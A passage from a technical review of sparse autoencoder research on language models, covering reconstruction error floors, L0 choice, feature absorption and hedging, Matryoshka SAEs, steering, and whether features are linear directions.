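This makes explained variance misleading. If the first principal component holds a share w of the variance, then

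total unexplained share = w · u₁ + (1 − w) · u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the unexplained shares within that component and outside it. SAEs reconstruct the component almost perfectly, so u₁ is close to zero and a large w hides the error elsewhere. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the component unexplained. For standard SAEs across the models, with 64 active latents, this figure was between 12% and 33%.

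The SAEs still had less error than PCA with 64 components, even when PCA could use a different 64 for each token. However, the SAEs had four times as many directions available as PCA. The description-length results for GPT-2 lack this kind of dense comparison.

A dominant direction also disrupts the choice of latents. Suppose an activation has a component of 10 along the first principal component. One latent in that direction can represent it with a value of 10. So can two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a value of 8.3, because their perpendicular parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise the larger total, so both solutions are equally good if enough latents can be active. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents per model that share the direction this way, and at most 2.6% of them reappeared in another training run. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the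 64 active latents overlapped with the first principal component in three of the models.

An L1 penalty is lower for the single latent (10 against 16.7). When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and reconstruction error hardly changed. Much of the instability therefore came from the training objective rather than from a lack of structure in the activations.

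### The error floor

If SAEs failed only because they had too few latents, error should keep falling towards zero as they grow. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that it seemed to level off instead. For SAEs with n latents, k of them active, on GPT-4's activations, they fitted the unexplained share of variance as

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

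The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second is a floor that depends only on k. With k = 128, the floor is 0.18. Increasing n from 131,072 to 16.8 million latents lowers the first term from 0.16 to 0.05 and the total error from 0.34 to 0.23, so the floor makes up about three quarters of the remaining error. With k = 32, the floor is slightly higher, at 0.20.

The apparent floor in SAE error can't be a true limit, since an SAE with unlimited latents would have no error. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain a range of components, some with much less structure than others. They trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise and found that error fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 activations. Ten times as many latents would reduce the error by 9% for noise and 45% for GPT-2, so a noisy component would look like a floor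 at any practical size. But so would any other component whose error falls slowly as latents are added.

Delisle and Tan's discovery doesn't explain the floor, because Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before training, which largely removes the effect of massive activations. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the floor's origin as unresolved and warns that published figures for the unexplained remainder, often called SAE "dark matter", measure different quantities.

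### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder by trying to predict it from the activation. Write the SAE's error as e = x − x̂. They looked for the matrix B that minimises the average of

‖Bx − e‖²

and called Bx the linear error and e − Bx the nonlinear error. (The regression also includes a constant.) The nonlinear share of the variance is what remains after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction:

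1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where R² is the share of the variance in x that the sum predicts.

Some errors are exactly linear functions of the activation. If an SAE lacks a latent for one feature, and that feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, then the error e is the activation's component along that direction. Other errors are mostly nonlinear. Suppose a feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the SAE sets values below 0.2 to zero but gets the rest right. The error then equals the strength below 0.2 and is zero above it, and the best straight-line fit explains only 28% of its variance.

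Engels and colleagues ran this regression for SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They fitted B to 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because they are easier to reconstruct. The prediction captured between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, and the share was lower for larger SAEs and for SAEs with higher L0.

A separate regression predicted the size of the error, ‖e‖², with an R² between 70% and 95%, but did much worse in the first and last few layers. Token identity, the number of active latents and the length of the activation were poorer predictors, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

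In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear share stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew, so almost all of the improvement came from the linear part. At other layers, the nonlinear share fell somewhat with SAE size. Increasing the number of active latents reduced it in every case tested.

The linear part includes more than the shrinkage of latents. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short. If B only corrected this, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation and the cosine between them would be 1, but it was about 0.5.

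### What the error could consist of

Engels and colleagues model the activation as a sparse sum plus a dense component. The SAE's error then comes from features it has not learned, the dense component, and mistakes it makes with features it has learned. They propose that linear error comes mostly from the first two and nonlinear error from the third.

They tested this on artificial data, using an SAE's reconstructions as the activations because reconstructions are sums of known directions. They hid some latents and added Gaussian noise either to the data, to imitate a dense component, or to the new reconstruction, to imitate mistakes. The estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, where some of the error from hidden features appeared as nonlinear even without noise. Superposition would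 have this effect, because no linear map can fully separate more features than there are dimensions. The two kinds of error therefore correspond to different causes only if the missing features are easy to separate from the rest.

#### Rare features

The linear error falls steadily with SAE size, as one would expect if larger dictionaries pick up rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a quantitative model of this. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), each new latent learns the next most common feature, and the reducible loss falls as n^(−α) with no floor, where n is the number of latents. With α = 0.1, though, a hundredfold increase in n removes only 37% of the reducible loss, so a long tail of rare features could be hard to distinguish from a floor.

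O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical text. These explained up to 20% more variance and had less linear error than SAEs trained on general text. This gives some support to the idea that general SAEs lack latents for rare medical features, but medical activations are probably also less varied, which would make them easier to reconstruct whatever they contain.

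Two of Engels and colleagues' experiments suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. They took an SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower in automated interpretability. These differences are small, and without a control trained on noise with the same covariance, they don't show how much sparse structure either part has.

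The other experiment used the fact that the squared length of a sparse sum can be a linear function of the sum. If perpendicular features fᵢ are either off or on with fixed strengths sᵢ, the dot product of their sum x with Σ sᵢfᵢ over all features is Σ sᵢ² over the active ones, which is exactly ‖x‖². A dense feature that varies evenly around zero has the same square for positive and negative values, so a linear function of the feature can't predict its square. The prediction of squared length was almost perfect for whole activations, and it was clearly worse for nonlinear error than for linear error. The result for whole activations is weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems, because any data far from zero relative to their spread would also allow accurate prediction. If μ is the mean of such data, ‖x‖² is approximately 2μ·x − ‖μ‖², which is linear in x.

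#### Noise and mistakes by the SAE

If the nonlinear error were noise in the activations that the language model doesn't use, adding it back to the reconstruction shouldn't improve predictions. Engels and colleagues found that adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the nonlinear error isn't just unused noise. It could still consist of mistakes in the reconstruction rather than information that the SAE missed, because adding it back would remove those mistakes and also reduce the loss.

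A weak encoder could cause such mistakes by choosing the wrong latents from a good dictionary. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a greedy search similar to orthogonal matching pursuit, which reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The encoder is therefore probably not the main cause in these dictionaries, although the result might differ for a dictionary trained with a better encoder. Curved features are another possible cause, because the few latents active at once represent straight directions and can only approximate a curve.

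#### A dense component

The best evidence from SAE error for a dense component comes from extrapolation. Engels and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the total error of SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and a constant to the nonlinear part of that error. The floor was higher than the constant, which implies that some linear error would remain even in an extremely large SAE. In their model, this remainder is the dense component, because a large enough SAE would have learned all the sparse features. But the estimate depends on both trends continuing far beyond the largest SAE tested, and a long tail of rare features could bend the total-error curve in a similar way.

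A more direct approach is to represent dense directions separately and measure how much the error falls. Delisle and Tan tested this with one direction by removing the first principal component from the activations, training an SAE on the rest and adding the component back to the SAE's output. Error outside the component fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested, so a single dominant direction accounts for little of this error in most of them. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a separate channel for several dense directions, which could test whether a larger dense subspace accounts for more.

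## What goes wrong when a method allows too few or too many active features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the choice of L0, usually treated as a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, also affects whether the SAE learns the right directions. If L0 is lower than the number of features that are really active, training favours a wrong dictionary over the correct one, even when the data are exact sparse sums of features.

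### Too few active latents

The experiments used artificial data with a known true L0, the average number of features active per input. The smaller dataset had five features at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly.

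They then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average L0. The SAE moved away from the correct solution. The latents for the last four features each acquired a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component was negative, and when it was zero, there was no mixing. Stronger correlations and lower L0 increased the mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

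The larger dataset had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned every direction. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

If L0 is too low early in training, raising it later may not fully correct the latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents were still wrong at the end, but the SAE learned the correct features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11.

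### Why mixing reduces the error

The effect appears even with two features, A and B, whose directions are at right angles. Each has strength 1 when active. A is always active and B is active half the time, so the true L0 is 1.5. Suppose an SAE has one latent and no biases, and reconstructs each activation by projecting it onto the latent's direction. Let θ be the angle by which this direction tilts from A towards B.

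When only A is active, the squared error is sin²θ. When both are active, the activation has a squared length of 2, and its projection has a squared length of (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 + sin 2θ, which leaves an error of 1 − sin 2θ. The mean squared error is therefore

½ sin²θ + ½ (1 − sin 2θ)

It is lowest when tan 2θ = 2, at an angle of about 32 degrees.

| Tilt towards B | Error with A alone | Error with A and B | Mean error |
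|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (correct for A) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6° | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 32° | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

A small tilt increases the error in proportion to the square of the angle when A is alone, but reduces it in proportion to the angle when both features are active. So the correct direction isn't a local minimum, and training moves away from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for TopK SAEs with any number of perpendicular features, provided some inputs contain more features than the SAE can activate.

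Their proof also leaves out biases, which matter in practice. In the example, A is constant, so a decoder bias could represent it. Their own version avoids this by leaving both features out of 20% of inputs, and a mixed direction still reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.15.

Biases probably also explain why mixing follows the sign of the correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's theorem predicts positive mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together, because feature strengths are positive, although they interpret it as covering negative mixing too. In their experiments, however, uncorrelated features didn't mix and anti-correlated ones mixed negatively. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a feature that the active latents leave out. Mixing then reduces reconstruction error only by correcting departures from that average, which are positive if the features occur together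 more often than chance and negative if less often.

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the method with the lowest curve, but this can favor a method that mixes features over one that finds the true dictionary. On the 50-feature data with an L0 of 5, the trained SAE, which mixed features, had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the exact feature directions had 4.88. The trained SAE had the lower error whenever L0 was below 11.

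### Too many active latents

If L0 is too high, several dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose A and B are perpendicular and only one is active at a time, but the SAE may use two latents. If its directions lie 20 degrees outside A and B, and so 130 degrees apart, it can reconstruct A exactly by giving the nearer latent a value of 1.23 and the other 0.45. It can reconstruct B by swapping these values. The correct directions also give zero error, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the two dictionaries.

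When L0 is too high, the training objective neither favours nor penalises the correct directions. This fits the finding that SAEs recovered when L0 started too high, but not when it started too low.

### Choosing L0 for a language model

To find a suitable L0 for a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. They propose decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions:

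c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. If the true directions are at right angles, a correct dictionary scores 0. Two latents that each contain a component of 0.2 along the same third feature have a cosine of 0.04. In the 50-feature data, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still roughly lowest there when they squeezed the features into 40 dimensions.

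In a language model, the measure can detect only widespread mixing. Pairs of random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. If every latent had a component of 0.13 along one shared direction, the average would rise to about 0.022. If only a tenth of the latents had that component, 1% of pairs would be affected and the average would barely change.

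Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing on more than 100 tasks worked best near that point. The similarity had a clear minimum for Llama but was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values for Gemma. On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

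Most open SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active latents. But they warn that the measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding an exact optimum, and that it agrees less well with probing when L0 is high. The measure also requires training many SAEs. They recommend combining it with other tests where labelled data exist. A procedure that adjusts L0 during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

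The best L0 depends on the size of the dictionary, so the value of 200 also isn't an estimate of how many features Gemma activates per token. For SAEs with only 25 latents trained on the 50-feature data, the similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. Gemma could similarly have many more active features than a dictionary of 32,768 latents can represent.

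The same L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others seemed to mix more features, judging by the activations' projections onto the decoder directions. Probes on JumpReLU SAEs performed better than probes on BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

The best L0 also depends on the task. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a higher one improved reconstruction and causal editing. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is below the elbow. The two recommendations have different aims, since an SAE could have a good average score across several tasks without having the correct directions.

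Changing L0 trades one kind of detection error for another, even when the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a true L0 of 34, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. Raising L0 increased recall, the share of a feature's occurrences on which its latent is active, but lowered precision, the share of the latent's activity that occurs when the feature is present.

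### Absorption

In the example with A and B, an SAE with two latents can do better than by tilting one direction, even if only one latent may be active at a time. One latent can point along A and the other along A + B. The reconstruction is then perfect with an L0 of 1, but the latent for A is inactive whenever B is active.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this failure absorption. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose "starts with S" is active on 25% of inputs, and "short" is active on 5%, all within that 25%. A correct SAE has an L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the "short" latent also includes the direction for "starts with S", the "starts with S" latent can stay off on that 5%, and L0 falls to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy. The L1 penalty also falls, from 0.30 to 0.27.

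The encoder can do this easily by subtracting the reading along "short" from the reading along "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four artificial features with these frequencies. It recovered all four when they were independent, but when one occurred only with another, it learned this pattern of absorption for that pair and still recovered the other two.

The reconstruction is perfect only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. If they vary independently by about 10%, a single latent loses about 0.01 out of a total squared length of 2. This error is small compared with the benefit of using one fewer active latent, so some variation in strength doesn't prevent absorption.

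They found a real case in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59. One latent activated on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for "starts with S" as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing it strongly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter, but removing only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect.

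To measure how often this happens, they looked for tokens that a probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter are silent. They counted a case as absorption if the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and clearly exceeded the next latent's effect. The absorption rate is

number of absorbed tokens / number of tokens the probe classifies correctly

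The cosine threshold is weak, since about one random direction in nine would pass it in 2,304 dimensions, so identifying absorption depends mostly on the test of the effect. The count is still likely to be too low because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent is only weakly active. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of open SAEs for Gemma and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0.

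SAEBench uses a version of this score that also counts partial absorption. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main latent misses three of ten cases and other latents cover them, so absorption is 30%.

Raising L0 helps only up to a point. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, latents for first letters detected them best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. At higher values, recall improved but precision fell. The best setting also varied between letters, and no SAE matched the linear probe.

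A related effect is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. In one SAE, separate latents responded to tokens beginning with upper-case and lower-case L. Chanin and colleagues added latents to a sparse probe one at a time and counted a split when the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by more than 0.03. Splits were more common at lower L0. Splitting is less harmful than absorption because a researcher can still find and combine the specific latents, whereas absorption leaves gaps in a latent that appears to represent the whole concept. Splitting can also have other causes, such as a curved feature.

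### Hedging

If the dictionary has no room for the specific feature, the general latent mixes it in instead. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. It is the same effect as the tilt towards B, but it comes from having too few latents rather than from too low an L0. For two perpendicular features of equal strength, the best tilt without biases satisfies

tan 2θ = 2p / q

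where p is the share of inputs with both features and q the share with the general one alone. With the frequencies from the absorption example, p is 5% and q is 20%, so the latent tilts by 13 degrees and its component along the specific feature is 0.24 times its component along the general one. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on such data and measured a ratio of about one quarter.

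They also tried features that don't imply each other. When two features were independent, the SAE's single latent learned the first correctly and the decoder bias took on the average amount of the second. When they were positively correlated, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty. A strong penalty prevented this, because mixing made the latent active more often. When they were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't remove it. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly in the correlated cases.

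| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Latents | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Error in the general latent | Encoder misses some cases | Encoder and decoder both mix features |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

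In language models, they measured hedging by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it on 250 million tokens. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. The hedging degree is

h = average of ( ‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_random δᵢ‖ )

where δᵢ is the difference between the direction of old latent i in this SAE and in a copy trained for equally long without new latents. P_new projects this difference onto the space spanned by the new directions, and P_random onto a space spanned by 64 random ones.

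On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was highest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. L0 had much less effect, though very low values increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs. In one case, a new latent for style sheets took its largest component from an old latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

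The random directions are a weak control because new latents and changes in old ones probably both lie in the directions where activations vary most, so they would overlap more than random directions even without hedging. The comparison between sizes is also uneven, because adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The results show that old latents change when new ones are added, but they don't measure how much of all the missing features the old latents contain.

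### Nested dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink, so changing the size can't remove both. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead train small and large dictionaries together. A Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, must reconstruct the activation several times, each time using only its first m latents:

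Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where the sum runs over several sizes m and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The smallest group has to work alone, so it learns general features, and later latents can add detail.

This adds a penalty for absorption that a standard SAE lacks. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is not. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest group's squared error for that word doubles from 1 to 2, because the "short" latent can't contribute to that group's reconstruction.

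Bussmann and colleagues saw absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", but another latent did. On artificial data with features arranged in a tree, a standard SAE absorbed general features while a Matryoshka SAE kept them active. On Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption and slightly more reconstruction error.

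Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increased with dictionary size in every type of SAE they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. With L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of eight measures for Gemma-2-2B, even though TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. They outperformed other types by 30% to 40% on absorption and on removing an unwanted association from a classifier. Above an L0 of 200 they were often no better, and on the smaller Pythia-160M their advantage on the classifier test disappeared. Chanin's audit excluded scores that diagnose a single failure, so its noise estimates don't cover absorption.

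*SynthSAEBench* confirms the benefit on artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched these features best despite poor reconstruction. The best average F1 for these SAEs was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained with labels.

The smallest group of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow dictionary, so it hedges. If that group had only one latent, then at the frequencies above, the latent for "starts with S" would tilt 13 degrees towards "short". Chanin and colleagues noticed that, in the encoder, hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature to the general latent, while absorption adds a negative one. They therefore gave each group's error its own weight so that the two effects could cancel.

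On four artificial features, a weight of 0.25 for the inner group gave a nearly perfect result. On Gemma-2-2B, they used groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved results on sparse probing, feature splitting and the separation of concepts compared with both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, while absorption stayed low. They couldn't explain why the test of removing unwanted associations favoured higher weights. They also show that one weight can't always balance every pair of features.

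Another remedy is to keep the same useful latents across training runs. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) repeatedly trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B and kept the encoder directions of the latents that most affected next-token predictions. After seven rounds, 197 latents remained, and new SAEs that reused them scored better on several SAEBench measures. But in the main version, these 197 latents don't count towards the limit on active latents, so some of the improvement could come from a higher total L0.

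### Consequences for steering

If L0 is too low, steering a model by adding a latent's direction also adds parts of other features. In an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a latent for French poetry has a negative Harry Potter component because the two rarely occur together. If that component is −0.2, adding the latent at strength 10 also adds −2 along the Harry Potter direction. The additive model has no negative strengths, so a negative amount of Harry Potter need not correspond to any concept the language model uses. A direction with several positive components could activate features for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish on the same token, a combination that never occurs in training.

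Under absorption, the general latent's decoder direction stays correct, so steering by adding it still works. But switching that latent off doesn't remove the concept from tokens where a specific latent supplies it, and adding the specific latent also adds the general feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they didn't test this. Karvonen and colleagues provide indirect support. They tested causal editing, and they also removed the latents for one concept to check whether other concepts survived. Both worked best at an L0 above 400, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into the same latent. A direct test would steer the same model with SAEs that differ only in L0 and compare the side effects.

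## Are features represented as straight directions?

In the artificial data that researchers used to study L0, every feature had a fixed direction, so the linearity assumption was true by construction. It may not be true of language models. Researchers have tested it by training probes, steering models and looking for features that lie along curves, but they haven't all tested the same claim.

### Several claims with one name

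The distinction between the strong and weak forms of the assumption comes from Lewis Smith's *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features is poor evidence that the rest are linear. Some of a network's knowledge might not even be stored as features. For example, a chess program could move its knights correctly using many small heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule.

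"Linear" can mean different things even for a single concept, such as male versus female. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings. The table lists them after the strong and weak forms.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every feature has its own direction | One feature that the network uses and that has no single direction |
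| Weak | Some features have their own direction | Only a failure to find any |
| Subspace | Pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen, all differ along the same line | Differences that point in unrelated directions |
| Measurement | A linear probe can read the concept | A concept that only a nonlinear probe can read |
| Intervention | Adding one vector changes the concept and nothing else | A vector that has no effect, or that changes other concepts too |

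Park and colleagues prove how the last three are related at the end of the model, where it chooses the next word. The model gives each word y the score λ · γ(y), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is a fixed vector for that word, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The log odds of two words are therefore

ln [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = λ · ( γ(queen) − γ(king) )

If the differences between all such pairs lie along one line, the same direction measures the concept for every pair, so the subspace version implies the measurement version.

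Steering requires a different vector, one that changes these log odds without changing those for other concepts. Suppose the word vectors have a gender direction of (1, 0) and a language direction of (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the activation changes the gender reading by 1 but also changes the language reading by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) changes the gender reading by 0.8 and does not change the language reading. Park and colleagues make the measuring and steering directions the same by replacing the ordinary dot product with one in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

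In experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, gender, plurality, translation and country–capital pairs had linear representations, but the relation between a part and its whole did not. The right angles reported between concepts are weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, found the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including in places where it should not occur. Lee and colleagues add in their survey that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space.

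### Making the claim testable

No counterexample can refute the weak form, since its defenders can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". Changing the definition of a feature can protect the strong form in a similar way, as Smith acknowledges in a LessWrong discussion, *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*

Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim has to specify one model, one layer, one feature, one dataset and how much error is allowed. It should also specify whether it is about how the model forms a representation or how the model uses it. A claim about formation requires that a linear map can predict the feature from the activation. A claim about use requires that changing the representation changes the model's output as a change in the feature should.

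Their best example of why these details matter is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers.

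A simple model shows how this can happen. Let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if not, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black when m × t is 1. If the activation contains m and t along two perpendicular directions, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with the two black cases at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the white cases, so the best linear probe gets only three of the four right. But if the dataset contained only positions in which Black is about to move, a linear probe for colour would work perfectly. Whether a linear probe succeeds on a given layer can therefore depend on how the feature is defined and which positions are chosen.

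A failed probe doesn't prove that a feature lacks a direction, because in superposition a feature can have its own direction and still be unreadable by any linear probe.

The layer and the exact place within it also matter because, in some places, what the model computes doesn't determine the angle between two directions, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains. Standard attention compares tokens by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key leaves these dot products, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. But it changes the angle between the query directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 90 to 53 degrees. This rescaling doesn't change the residual stream, so angles there are unaffected.

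Lee and colleagues propose a definition that covers one feature at a time, but SAEs rely on nearly all the features in a layer being linear. Tests of individual features can refute that broader claim but can't establish it.

### Evidence from probes and steering

Many individual features have passed tests of linearity. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes linear representations of places and dates, and a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements across several topics. Steering experiments provide causal evidence. Researchers have changed the sentiment of a model's text by adding a vector to its activations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, increasing the value of one SAE latent shifted the model's answers towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

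Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, the steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector.

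The first of these findings connects two of the versions in the table, because where the subspace version is closer to being true, the intervention version is too. Braun concludes that steering fails when a behaviour has a nonlinear representation that a single direction can't approximate. But it might also fail because a behaviour involves several linear features that vary from question to question. Vectors obtained with different prompt styles pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with each behaviour having one special direction, unless the vectors share a component that produces most of the effect.

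### Why training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified model of language, that next-token training promotes linear representations. This happens because of the softmax with its usual loss, and because gradient descent tends to converge to certain solutions among the many that fit the data. The formula for the log odds helps explain why. Suppose that replacing "he" with "she" in a text should raise the odds of every female word against its male counterpart by the same factor. If the difference between the two words' vectors is the same in every pair, adding one fixed vector to the activation makes all these changes at once.

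This argument and Park and colleagues' theorems apply to the last layer, where the model takes dot products with word vectors. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including refusal and flattery, in which probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. They also note that most of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer, and regard the mismatch as an open problem. Researchers often apply SAEs to middle layers, so the theorems do little to justify this use.

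*Beyond the Black Box* describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. If the conditions were met, linearity wouldn't depend on chance details of a training run. The theorem doesn't determine which case applies to a given property.

### When linear relations appear

Older results on word vectors showed that some relations are represented more linearly than others. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". On a larger and more varied test, the same method scored below 30%.

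In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues found one condition that predicts when such relations are linear in language models. They looked for a linear map that turns a middle-layer activation for a subject, such as France, into the final activation for the related object, such as Paris:

h_object = W h_subject + b

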